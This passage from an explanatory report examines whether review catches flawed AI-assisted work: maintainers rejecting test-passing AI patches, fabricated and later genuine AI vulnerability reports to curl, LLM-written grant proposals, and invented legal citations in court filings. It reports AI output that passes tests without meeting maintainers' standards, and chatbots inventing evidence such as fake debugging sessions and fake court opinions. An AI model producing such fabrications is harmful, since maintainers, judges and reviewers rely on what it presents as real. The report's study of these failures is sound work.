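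None of these figures measures how many merged changes were wrong. A merge rate of 61% could result from good code or from lenient reviewers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow merged changes for months and trace later faults back to them. The data are also ageing quickly. One study's Copilot pull requests cover only 11 weeks, starting in May 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then.

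### When passing the tests counts as success

Benchmarks of coding ability usually skip code review and accept any solution that passes automatic tests. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real problems from 12 software projects, and a program marks each solution right or wrong by running tests on it.

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, asked whether solutions that pass the tests would also satisfy the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (small code changes) for 95 of the problems. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. They came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged, without being told who had written each patch.

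The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably over small points on which reviewers differ. METR divides the models' acceptance rates by this 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR's averages imply that, before this adjustment, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Even after it, the refusal rate for those patches is roughly half.

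The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on just 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted acceptance rate for the AI patches, about 55%, could therefore be anywhere from roughly 46% to 68%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty, but the tests were more lenient than the maintainers across the whole range.

Refusals fell into three main groups: patches that did not solve the problem or had bugs, patches that broke other code, and patches of poor quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two groups contain hidden errors. A poorly written patch may still work correctly, so the gap between how many patches pass the tests and how many maintainers accept overstates how many faulty patches the tests let through. The mix of failures also changed between models.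 Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but more of its patches failed on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

The conditions differed somewhat from real code review. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a change after the first review. On the other hand, the maintainers did not count the lack of new tests against the patches, although they would normally expect tests with a change. They also could not run the projects' own tests because the problems were old, but they knew that the patches had passed a test-based check.

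It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate, but when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference was much smaller and could easily have been chance. Some newer benchmarks include maintainers' standards in their scoring. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped design, each with criteria a change must meet for them to accept it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a solution that fails any of these criteria scores zero in the benchmark's current version.

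Cognition reported that even the most capable models of the time struggled on the benchmark. The company sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such tools. Stronger models have also come out since June. The result suggests that the gap between passing tests and deserving a merge persisted in models newer than those METR studied, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

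Tests can still work well as a first filter. In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had not suffered from poor AI-written pull requests as other projects had. About 200 automatic jobs check each change, and the maintainers don't need to spend time on a change until it passes. Security reports to the same project had no such filter, and false ones arrived in large numbers.

### False reports to curl

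From April 2019, curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that connects projects with security researchers. The payments ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Most reports were wrong even before LLMs became common, but the maintainers could usually recognise the bad ones quickly. By January 2024, the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities and 77 (19%) ordinary bugs or something similar.

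That became harder in late 2023. One user claimed that details of an unpublished fix had leaked onto the internet and that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had helped to find the leak. The report mixed up facts from older flaws, and Stenberg soon dismissed it. A second report, on December 28, was more convincing. It described a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and it was written in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the fault, then questioned the reporter until the afternoon, when he closed the case. He concluded that better-looking rubbish does more harm because it takes longer to reject.

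Later reports included invented evidence. In May 2025, one described an attack on curl's support for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. A reviewer who only checked that the report contained a demonstration would have accepted it, but one who ran the demonstration would have discovered the fabrication.

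By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", a dismissive term for careless AI output. Most of the false reports were therefore not obviously AI-written. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent them, but he could not prove it, and some were no doubt ordinary human mistakes.

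Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. When 15% of reports are genuine, the team has to read about seven to find one vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 person-hours. At 5%, it has to read 20, which takes 30 to 240. Some of the team had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

The project tried several deterrents:

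- A form asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped doing so.
- HackerOne lowered the reputation of users who sent invalid reports, but newcomers had little reputation to lose.
- Bans had little effect because people could open a new account.
- Public ridicule worked to some degree, but not well enough to end the problem.

Stenberg also considered charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was good. He decided against it because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

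At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. Over nearly seven years, the scheme had cost more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 vulnerabilities. Brockmeier cites a February 4 comment by Stenberg suggesting that the change made little difference at first. Later that month, Stenberg wrote that the flow of reports had largely stopped. He wasn't sure why, because the move to GitHub might also have put people off. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without payments.

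### True reports in greater numbers

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports arriving from March came in at about twice the 2025 rate by April, but 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities. More of the others described real bugs than before. Judging by the length and wording of the reports, almost every reporter now used AI.

| Reports to curl | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
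|---|---|---:|---:|
| Up to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% | 19% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% | Not given |
| Spring 2026 | Up to 7 a week or more | 15–16% | About 43% (2026 average) |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

The share of reports that found something real, whether a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, rose from about a third to well over half. The improvement may be slightly larger, because not all of the "informative" reports in the first row described bugs. The share that found vulnerabilities only returned to about its old level.

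Better reports did not reduce the team's workload. For each genuine vulnerability, the team must verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an explanation. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports. He already worked about 50 hours a week, with more in the evenings, and for the first time his wife was worried about his hours.

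In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers returned to neglected features and reviewed waiting pull requests, and in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. They feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive at once in August, but only seven came in the first week, and one was a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026).

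The quieter week did not become a trend. In October, curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including its first high-severity one in three years. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw with the company's scanning tool. A malicious server could exploit it to run code on a computer that was uploading a file, though Stenberg considered a crash much more likely (*curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts). The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward.

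By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. That is almost as many as the paid scheme had uncovered in nearly seven years.

### Better models, no reward or different reporters?

The end of payments came just before the improvement but can't explain all of it, because the number of true reports also rose. Ending payments would have given people less reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced, which fits the drop in reports in February. But at two or three reports a week, of which 5% are genuine, a project learns of about one vulnerability every two months, and removing every false report wouldn't change that. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, which at a rate of 15–16% means about one vulnerability a week.

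Evidence from other projects also weakens the idea that payments explain the flood of false reports. Ruby, Node and Rails paid for reports too, but HackerOne's figures showed that the number they received had stayed flat or fallen while curl's rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk in early 2026, an audience member described a 600% increase in poor reports to a project that had never offered a reward. So payments were neither sufficient nor necessary for such a flood, although they may well have made curl's worse.

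The Linux kernel is a useful comparison because curl's decision about payments did not apply to it. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, says its security list received two or three reports a week two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). AI slop raised that to about ten a week, and since the beginning of 2026 the list has received between five and ten a day, most of them correct. In *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, noticed the same sudden improvement but could not explain it. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and git, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the trend too, although people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer.

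A change across so many projects suggests that better AI tools were the main cause, but it was more gradual than the word "overnight" implies. Google's Big Sleep team sent curl an accurate AI-assisted report in August 2025, while the project was still paying for reports and still receiving false ones. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly from the AI tool ZeroPath, and about 50 led to fixes. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* for December 13, 2025 that all three vulnerabilities curl was preparing to announce had come from AI tools. Two of the six reports that week were clearly slop.

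Good and bad AI reports reached the same project in the same weeks, so the difference must have come from the tools or the people using them, which are hard to separate. Rogers, the Google team and the security company Aisle used specialised systems and knew how to assess the results, whereas many people who sent false reports seem to have asked a general chatbot to find a flaw and believed its answer. General models may later have improved enough for less skilled users to get good results too. Stenberg notes that reporters now often include a working demonstration, which used to take a lot of skill and now takes "a prompt or two".

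Reporters rarely mention which model they used, so curl's records can't show whether better models or more skilled reporters explain the good reports. Researchers could test this by giving the same version of curl to older and newer models, with both simple and expert instructions, and asking maintainers to judge the findings without knowing how they were produced. If newer models did well even with simple instructions, that would suggest the models made the difference. If only expert instructions produced good reports, skilled reporters would deserve more of the credit. For now, the most plausible explanation is that better tools led to the true reports, while the end of payments may have helped to remove some of the false ones.

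### Floods of false and true reports

When most of the reports a project receives are false, they waste its time, and it can use crude measures to refuse them as long as these don't put off too many people with real findings. Once most reports are true, the same measures would leave real faults in the code. Some readers urged Stenberg to ignore anything that involved AI. He replied that this would leave curl's users exposed, and the high-severity flaw in October supports his view.

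Tarreau saw duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. If two well-meaning researchers can find a flaw within days of each other, an attacker with similar tools probably can too. Duplicates also add work. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said they had made its security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as Slashdot reports in *Linus Torvalds*. He asked people who found bugs with AI to read the documentation and send a patch too.

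Most of the reports deserve attention, so more careful filtering can't solve this problem. The project needs more people, less work per report or a higher threshold for what counts as urgent. Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he did not expect much to change. From October 26, curl therefore required people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Attackers also learn of these flaws a little earlier, but the maintainers accepted that risk because the flaws are minor.

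AI reports still contain plausible errors, but many are now about how serious a fault is. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers classed only five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. Three others were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the last would have introduced the flaw that the report warned about, which the code did not have.

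The maintainers' standard affects these numbers, because they had recently decided to treat some minor vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. Many of the faults could occur only with combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Some of the reports included a patch that was nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the scan later that month, eleven of the bugs still had no fix.

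## Do grant panels reward fluent proposals?

A grant panel can't run the studies that applicants propose, so fluent text can influence its decisions more than it can in code review. The evidence for this influence is mixed. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, proposals with more signs of LLM writing were somewhat more likely to be funded. Proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across most non-medical fields, showed no clear link. Companies applying for European funds did worse with heavily LLM-written text. These studies measure originality and success but not errors, so they can't show whether LLMs help unsound projects win funding.

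### What a panel has to go on

At the UK research councils, outside experts score each application from 1 to 6, and applications with low averages go no further. Panel members read the experts' scores and comments, score the remaining applications themselves, and then meet to rank them. The criteria include the vision, the approach, the team's ability to deliver, ethics and cost. A careful reviewer can check, for example, whether the cited papers support the premise or whether the sample is large enough, but nobody can check whether the idea will work.

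Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* that there is also no correct score to compare reviewers' scores with. Even a project's outcome is an unfair test, because a team may have had good reasons to develop a vaccine that it later abandoned because of unexpected side effects. Researchers could still run planted-error experiments on proposals, but they can't calculate how often panels fund the wrong projects.

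Reviewers don't agree much either. In data on 2,267 recent UK applications, Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between the scores of two outside experts. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely two separate groups of k reviewers would agree if each group averaged its scores and r is the correlation between two individuals:

agreement between groups = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

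With r at 0.24, the scores of two groups of three reviewers would correlate at only 0.49. Reaching 0.8 would take 13 reviewers per group. Panel members agreed more closely, at 0.38, but they had all read the same experts' comments before scoring, so their opinions were not independent.

Reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals they know more about, according to earlier research that Thelwall and colleagues cite. A proposal may therefore benefit if none of its reviewers knows the subject well, and such reviewers are the most likely to miss a plausible error. When a funder has several aims, such as quality, novelty and collaboration, it is hard to tell what decides the outcome. In *Inside the Funding Process*, Kolarz and Machado (2025) describe this problem in their evaluation of an Austrian programme.

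### LLM-assisted proposals at two US agencies

Most studies of grants cover only the winners, because funders keep rejected proposals confidential. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two large US universities, including the rejected ones, as well as the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards by the two agencies. The data run from 2021 to 2025. The team released the paper in January 2026, and PNAS published it in August.

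To estimate LLM use, Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reduce abstracts from 2021 to bullet points and expand them again. They then compared how often particular words appeared in the original and rewritten sentences. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, the best estimate from that word alone is that an LLM modified a quarter of the new sentences. The actual method combines many words and finds the share of LLM-modified sentences that best fits the text.

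Estimated LLM use in the abstracts rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of LLM use and another with an estimated share of around 10 to 15%. The estimate for a single abstract is uncertain because an abstract has few sentences. The estimates also don't show whether the applicant checked the text or used an LLM to come up with the idea.

Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive each abstract was by converting it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating its average distance from the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each investigator's proposals and awards with the same person's others, allowing for field, year and funding amount. The table shows the estimated change from low LLM involvement (the 25th percentile) to high involvement (the 75th).

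| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No clear link | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from funded projects | No clear link | About 5% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited in their field | No clear link | No clear link |

The confidential proposals were also less distinctive when they showed more LLM use, so the pattern existed before funding decisions were made. This may mean that LLMs lead applicants towards familiar ideas, but an LLM can also make an abstract resemble others by changing only its wording. Proposals that used an LLM might also look closer to the comparison abstracts because many of those from 2023 and 2024 were themselves partly LLM-written. Comparing every proposal only with awards made before ChatGPT would help to rule out this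 last explanation.

The result for highly cited papers is tentative because even important papers had little time to be cited. The projects began in 2023 or 2024, and Qian and colleagues counted citations up to November 2025.

### What else could explain the NIH result

The link between LLM use and NIH funding is a correlation, and it is clear only when Qian and colleagues compare proposals from the same investigator. Without that comparison, the estimated advantage is about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. One explanation is that weaker applicants use LLMs more, which would hide a benefit in comparisons between different people.

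Comparing proposals from the same applicant removes lasting differences in ability, but the proposals can still differ in other ways. An investigator might use an LLM more on a safe continuation of earlier work, which could be more likely to win funding anyway. A resubmission might also contain more LLM text because the applicant has revised it more often, and succeed because it answers the reviewers' earlier objections.

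The NIH result is also probably less precise than it looks. The number of observations rises from 1,783 in the simplest model to 5,632 in the one that compares investigators with themselves, which suggests that the latter model counts a proposal with several investigators several times. The uncertainty calculation accounts for repeated observations of the same investigator, but not of the same proposal.

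The apparent difference between the agencies in funding success is also uncertain. The NIH estimate is 0.19, and the NSF estimate on the same scale is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.21. That interval includes the NIH estimate, so LLM use might have helped applicants equally at both agencies. The evidence for a difference in the number of papers is stronger, because the agencies' confidence intervals for that outcome don't overlap.

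In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the team can only speculate about why NIH reviewers favoured these proposals. One suggestion is that the NIH rewards incremental projects that will reliably produce papers, and that LLMs help applicants present their work that way. The difference between agencies doesn't seem to come from the subjects they fund, since it also appeared within biomedical research, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026). Readability probably doesn't explain it either, since abstracts with more LLM involvement had more complex prose.

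Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli (2026), in *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding*, studied all applications by companies to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. By the end of 2024, around 40% of the abstracts contained LLM-modified text. Proposals that relied heavily on LLMs scored lower and were less likely to win funding. This may partly reflect which companies used LLMs, since use was higher among younger and less innovative companies and in countries with weaker English and less research spending. Among proposals that companies submitted more than once, the study found no sign that adopting LLM writing lowered the scores.

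The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, the heaviest LLM users may have been weaker applicants on average, which would make LLM writing look less helpful than it is in a simple comparison. After allowing for this, the NIH data suggest a modest benefit and the European data show no clear effect. A funder could test the effect directly by randomly giving reviewers either an original proposal or an LLM-polished version of it. Planting the same error in both versions would also show whether polish makes errors harder to notice.

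### Scores before and after the work is done

An experiment in AI research better shows what reviewers miss when they see only a plan. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had scored in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code.

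| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects these final differences could be chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is much less likely to be chance. A panel that funded the ideas with the highest initial scores would have gained little, because those scores mostly predicted the final ones poorly. For AI ideas, higher initial excitement scores tended to go with lower final ones.

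The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, many of them assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives. They also noticed faults that had received little attention earlier, such as missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers could not have known in advance that an experiment would fail, but a careful reader of the plan might have found some of the other faults.

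Some AI ideas also required more work than a small project allowed. One plan was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the AI projects and none of the human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the main result, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the gap.

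Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may come from luck in the first round. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) estimated an overall score of about 4.80 for AI ideas and 5.27 for the AI ideas that a person had picked as the best. The 24 AI ideas that researchers later carried out had averaged 5.38 in that first round. If these were ordinary AI ideas with lucky first scores, a second rating alone would lower their average by about 0.6 points, but the actual fall was almost 2 points.

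Unlike a grant panel, the experiment's reviewers saw no budget or track record, and they judged only ideas for prompting language models, which take much less time and money to test than most funded research. The experiment also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current systems. Newer systems may produce sounder ideas or more convincing bad ones. Still, overall scores for the human ideas also fell by 0.6 points, so reviewers overestimated projects even when no AI had proposed them.

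### More applications with similar scores

Panels also have less time for each proposal because the number of applications is rising. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications grew by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. That implies growth of about 34% in 2025 alone. With 57% more applications and the same number of grants, a scheme that funded one application in five in 2022 would fund about one in eight.

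The increases in applications ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. *The numbers tell the story* (2025), from the Brussels university VUB, reports that applications to two other European schemes rose by 86.5% and 80% in a single year, and names AI writing tools as one of several causes. Rees and Wilsdon think AI has contributed significantly but accept that the data can't establish how much. Most of the growth came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so improved tools are a more likely cause than the release itself. Researchers who lost other funding may also have applied more often.

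Scores have bunched together at the top. Only about 5% of applications for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The proposals may have improved, or the writing may have hidden weaknesses that reviewers used to notice; the scores don't show which. Rees calls the trend "quality compression" and says that "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, 2026).

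When proposals differ less, reviewers' disagreements matter more. In the UK data, a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers' scores implies that about 24% of the variation in individual scores reflects qualities that reviewers agree on. If better writing halved this shared variation and left the disagreements unchanged, the correlation would fall to about 0.14. Some of the lost agreement may have come from a shared bias against poor English, so science may not be worse off without it. But unless reviewers make up for the lost information by checking proposals more carefully, their choices will depend more on chance.

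Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that funders should accept this and consider drawing lots among good proposals, as some already do. A lottery would spare reviewers from fine distinctions they can't make reliably. However, it would not remove unsound projects, and if 95% of applications pass the threshold, nearly everyone would enter the draw. Reviewers would still need a harder test of substance to decide who qualifies. Limiting applications, as the NIH does with its cap of six per investigator each year, also reduces the workload without providing such a test.

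Funders might use LLMs to reject the weakest proposals early. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already does this, with people checking the proposals that the software would reject. Thelwall and colleagues tested the idea on the UK applications with six fairly small models that could run inside a secure system. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual outside experts, slightly below the 0.24 between experts. The correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panel members. Gemma was given only the vision and approach sections, and current models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what an LLM could do.

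A high correlation between a model's scores and reviewers' scores would only show that the model reproduces the reviewers' preferences, including any bias toward polished writing. Thelwall and colleagues describe an earlier test on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. Five models read both the summaries and the full texts, and none agreed more closely with the experts after reading the full text. The sample was small, but there is little sign that these models used the extra detail to judge the plans better.

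### Judging people by their past work

Rees and Wilsdon propose that funders give less weight to the written proposal and more to the applicants, their team and their earlier research. AI tools could build a profile of each candidate's publications, collaborations, methods and career. Funders could then shortlist people whose record supports the claims in their application. Rees and Wilsdon reject a ban on AI writing because funders could not enforce it.

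The main advantage of judging applicants on past work is that reviewers can test it. They can read the papers, rerun the analysis or ask whether another laboratory has repeated the result. But only counting publications and citations would also be superficial. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM users already post more papers, so a long list of publications may soon be no better a guide than a fluent proposal. Reading a few of an applicant's papers carefully would provide better evidence, but panels are short of time.

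Judging applicants by their record also favours those who have already had grants, since the money helps them produce the work that wins the next one. RoRI warns that such systems could disadvantage early-career researchers, under-represented groups, less prestigious institutions and new fields. Rees suggests judging track record relative to career stage, so that new researchers don't compete directly with professors. This would not help much with applicants who have almost no record. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which had the largest rise in applications of the schemes RoRI names, are for early-career researchers, so this scheme would have difficulty relying on past work instead of the proposal's text.

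## Why do invented cases keep reaching judges?

An invented court case should be one of the easiest errors to expose, because anyone with access to a legal database can look it up, and the opponent in a lawsuit has a strong motive to do so. Yet by October 2026 one researcher had listed more than 2,200 matters in which a court dealt with false AI output. One reason is that the people who handle a filing often assume somebody else has checked it. Another is that looking up a case exposes only the crudest errors, since a filing may cite a real case but badly misstate its content.

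### Who reads a filing before the judge rules

The clerk who accepts a filing doesn't check the law in it, so the first check is the signer's own inquiry, which Rule 11 requires in US federal courts. The opponent then reads and answers the filing. Finally, the judge reads both sides, often with help from law clerks, who are junior lawyers and not the clerks who accept filings.

Lawyers who sign filings skip the first check for fairly ordinary reasons. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* studied 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that the court or the opponent attributed to AI. Half of the firms involved were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. But small firms dominate the US profession, so they would make up much of the list even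 if large firms were just as careless.

Some filers may not realise that they are relying on AI. In autumn 2026, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in London. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). People without lawyers often can't afford the commercial databases they would need to check a case.

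The opponent's check works best when the opponent has a lawyer, a database subscription and enough money at stake to justify the hours. It can also fail when both sides rely on unchecked AI output. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI.

### Counting the cases that courts wrote about

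The main public record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, usually fabricated citations. It also includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year.

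| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---:|---:|
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | – |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 2.9 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |

The first two counts come from MPR News (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The list grew much faster in early 2026 than in 2025, but then the pace levelled off at about five cases a day. This could mean that false filings are no longer becoming more frequent, or that Charlotin can't process any more than that. Some of the added cases also date from earlier years. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the October total leaves 939, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of December.

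About two-thirds of the cases are American. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the records on October 12 and counted 1,492 US entries out of 2,184. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Pfefferkorn's download a year earlier had almost the same split, with 160 US cases by people without lawyers and 114 by lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

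Invented cases also appear regularly in Canada and the UK, though in smaller numbers than in the US. Of the 50 most recent entries in a late May version of Charlotin's list, 43 were American, six Canadian and one English. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. A barrister's separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October. Differences between countries may partly reflect how many rulings their courts publish.

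None of these figures measures how often people file invented cases. The number on the list is roughly

filings with false material × share that someone notices × share of those that a court discusses in writing,

minus any rulings that Charlotin has not found. Suppose there are 10,000 false filings a year and 5% of them lead to a written ruling. The list grows by 500. If judges and opponents then start looking up every case and the share rises to 10%, the list grows by 1,000 without a single extra fabrication. Both factors have probably risen since 2023, because more people use LLMs and more lawyers know what to look for. The list can't separate the two.

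Rule 11 keeps some cases off the list, because a judge may never write about a paper that the signer withdraws or corrects within the rule's 21-day grace period. State courts also seem underrepresented. They handle most US litigation, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted about 720 federal and 340 state cases in Charlotin's data at the start of June. The research services Lexis and Westlaw put warnings on rulings that discuss false citations. Lexis had marked 889 and Westlaw 797, and over three-quarters of those were federal.

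### Who notices?

Nobody seems to have measured how often the opponent, the judge or the judge's staff is the first to notice an invented case. The database records the court, the type of party, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but not who found the error.

Individual cases show that other lawyers, the court or the filer can catch the errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. In Delaware, the court discovered invented authorities in a brief, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a Louisiana judge, Jerry Edwards Jr., found fabricated quotations in a brief that a lawyer had written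 with Claude. Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, corrected two of its own false citations a week after filing them, according to Charlotin's summary of the case.

These examples can't show which reader catches the most false citations, but researchers could find out by reading the rulings, as Pfefferkorn did to identify the law firms. The rulings would still leave out the errors that everyone missed. To count those, someone would have to check the citations in a random sample of old filings and see how many false ones the courts never mentioned.

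### What five episodes show about the check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 personal injury case in New York, the airline's lawyers checked the passenger's brief and caught its invented cases. The passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, partly because their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had persisted instead of correcting the record.

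A copy of an opinion proves little unless it comes from an independent source, and even those can be wrong. The judge attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially added its full text and linked it to other cases, then removed the text within days. If they hadn't, a lawyer checking whether the case was real could have found it in either database.

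The English High Court dealt with two sets of false citations in its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. The council's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies, but the claimant's side dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that the barrister had either used it or knowingly included false cases. In the second, a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor relied on it without the checks a lawyer would normally make.

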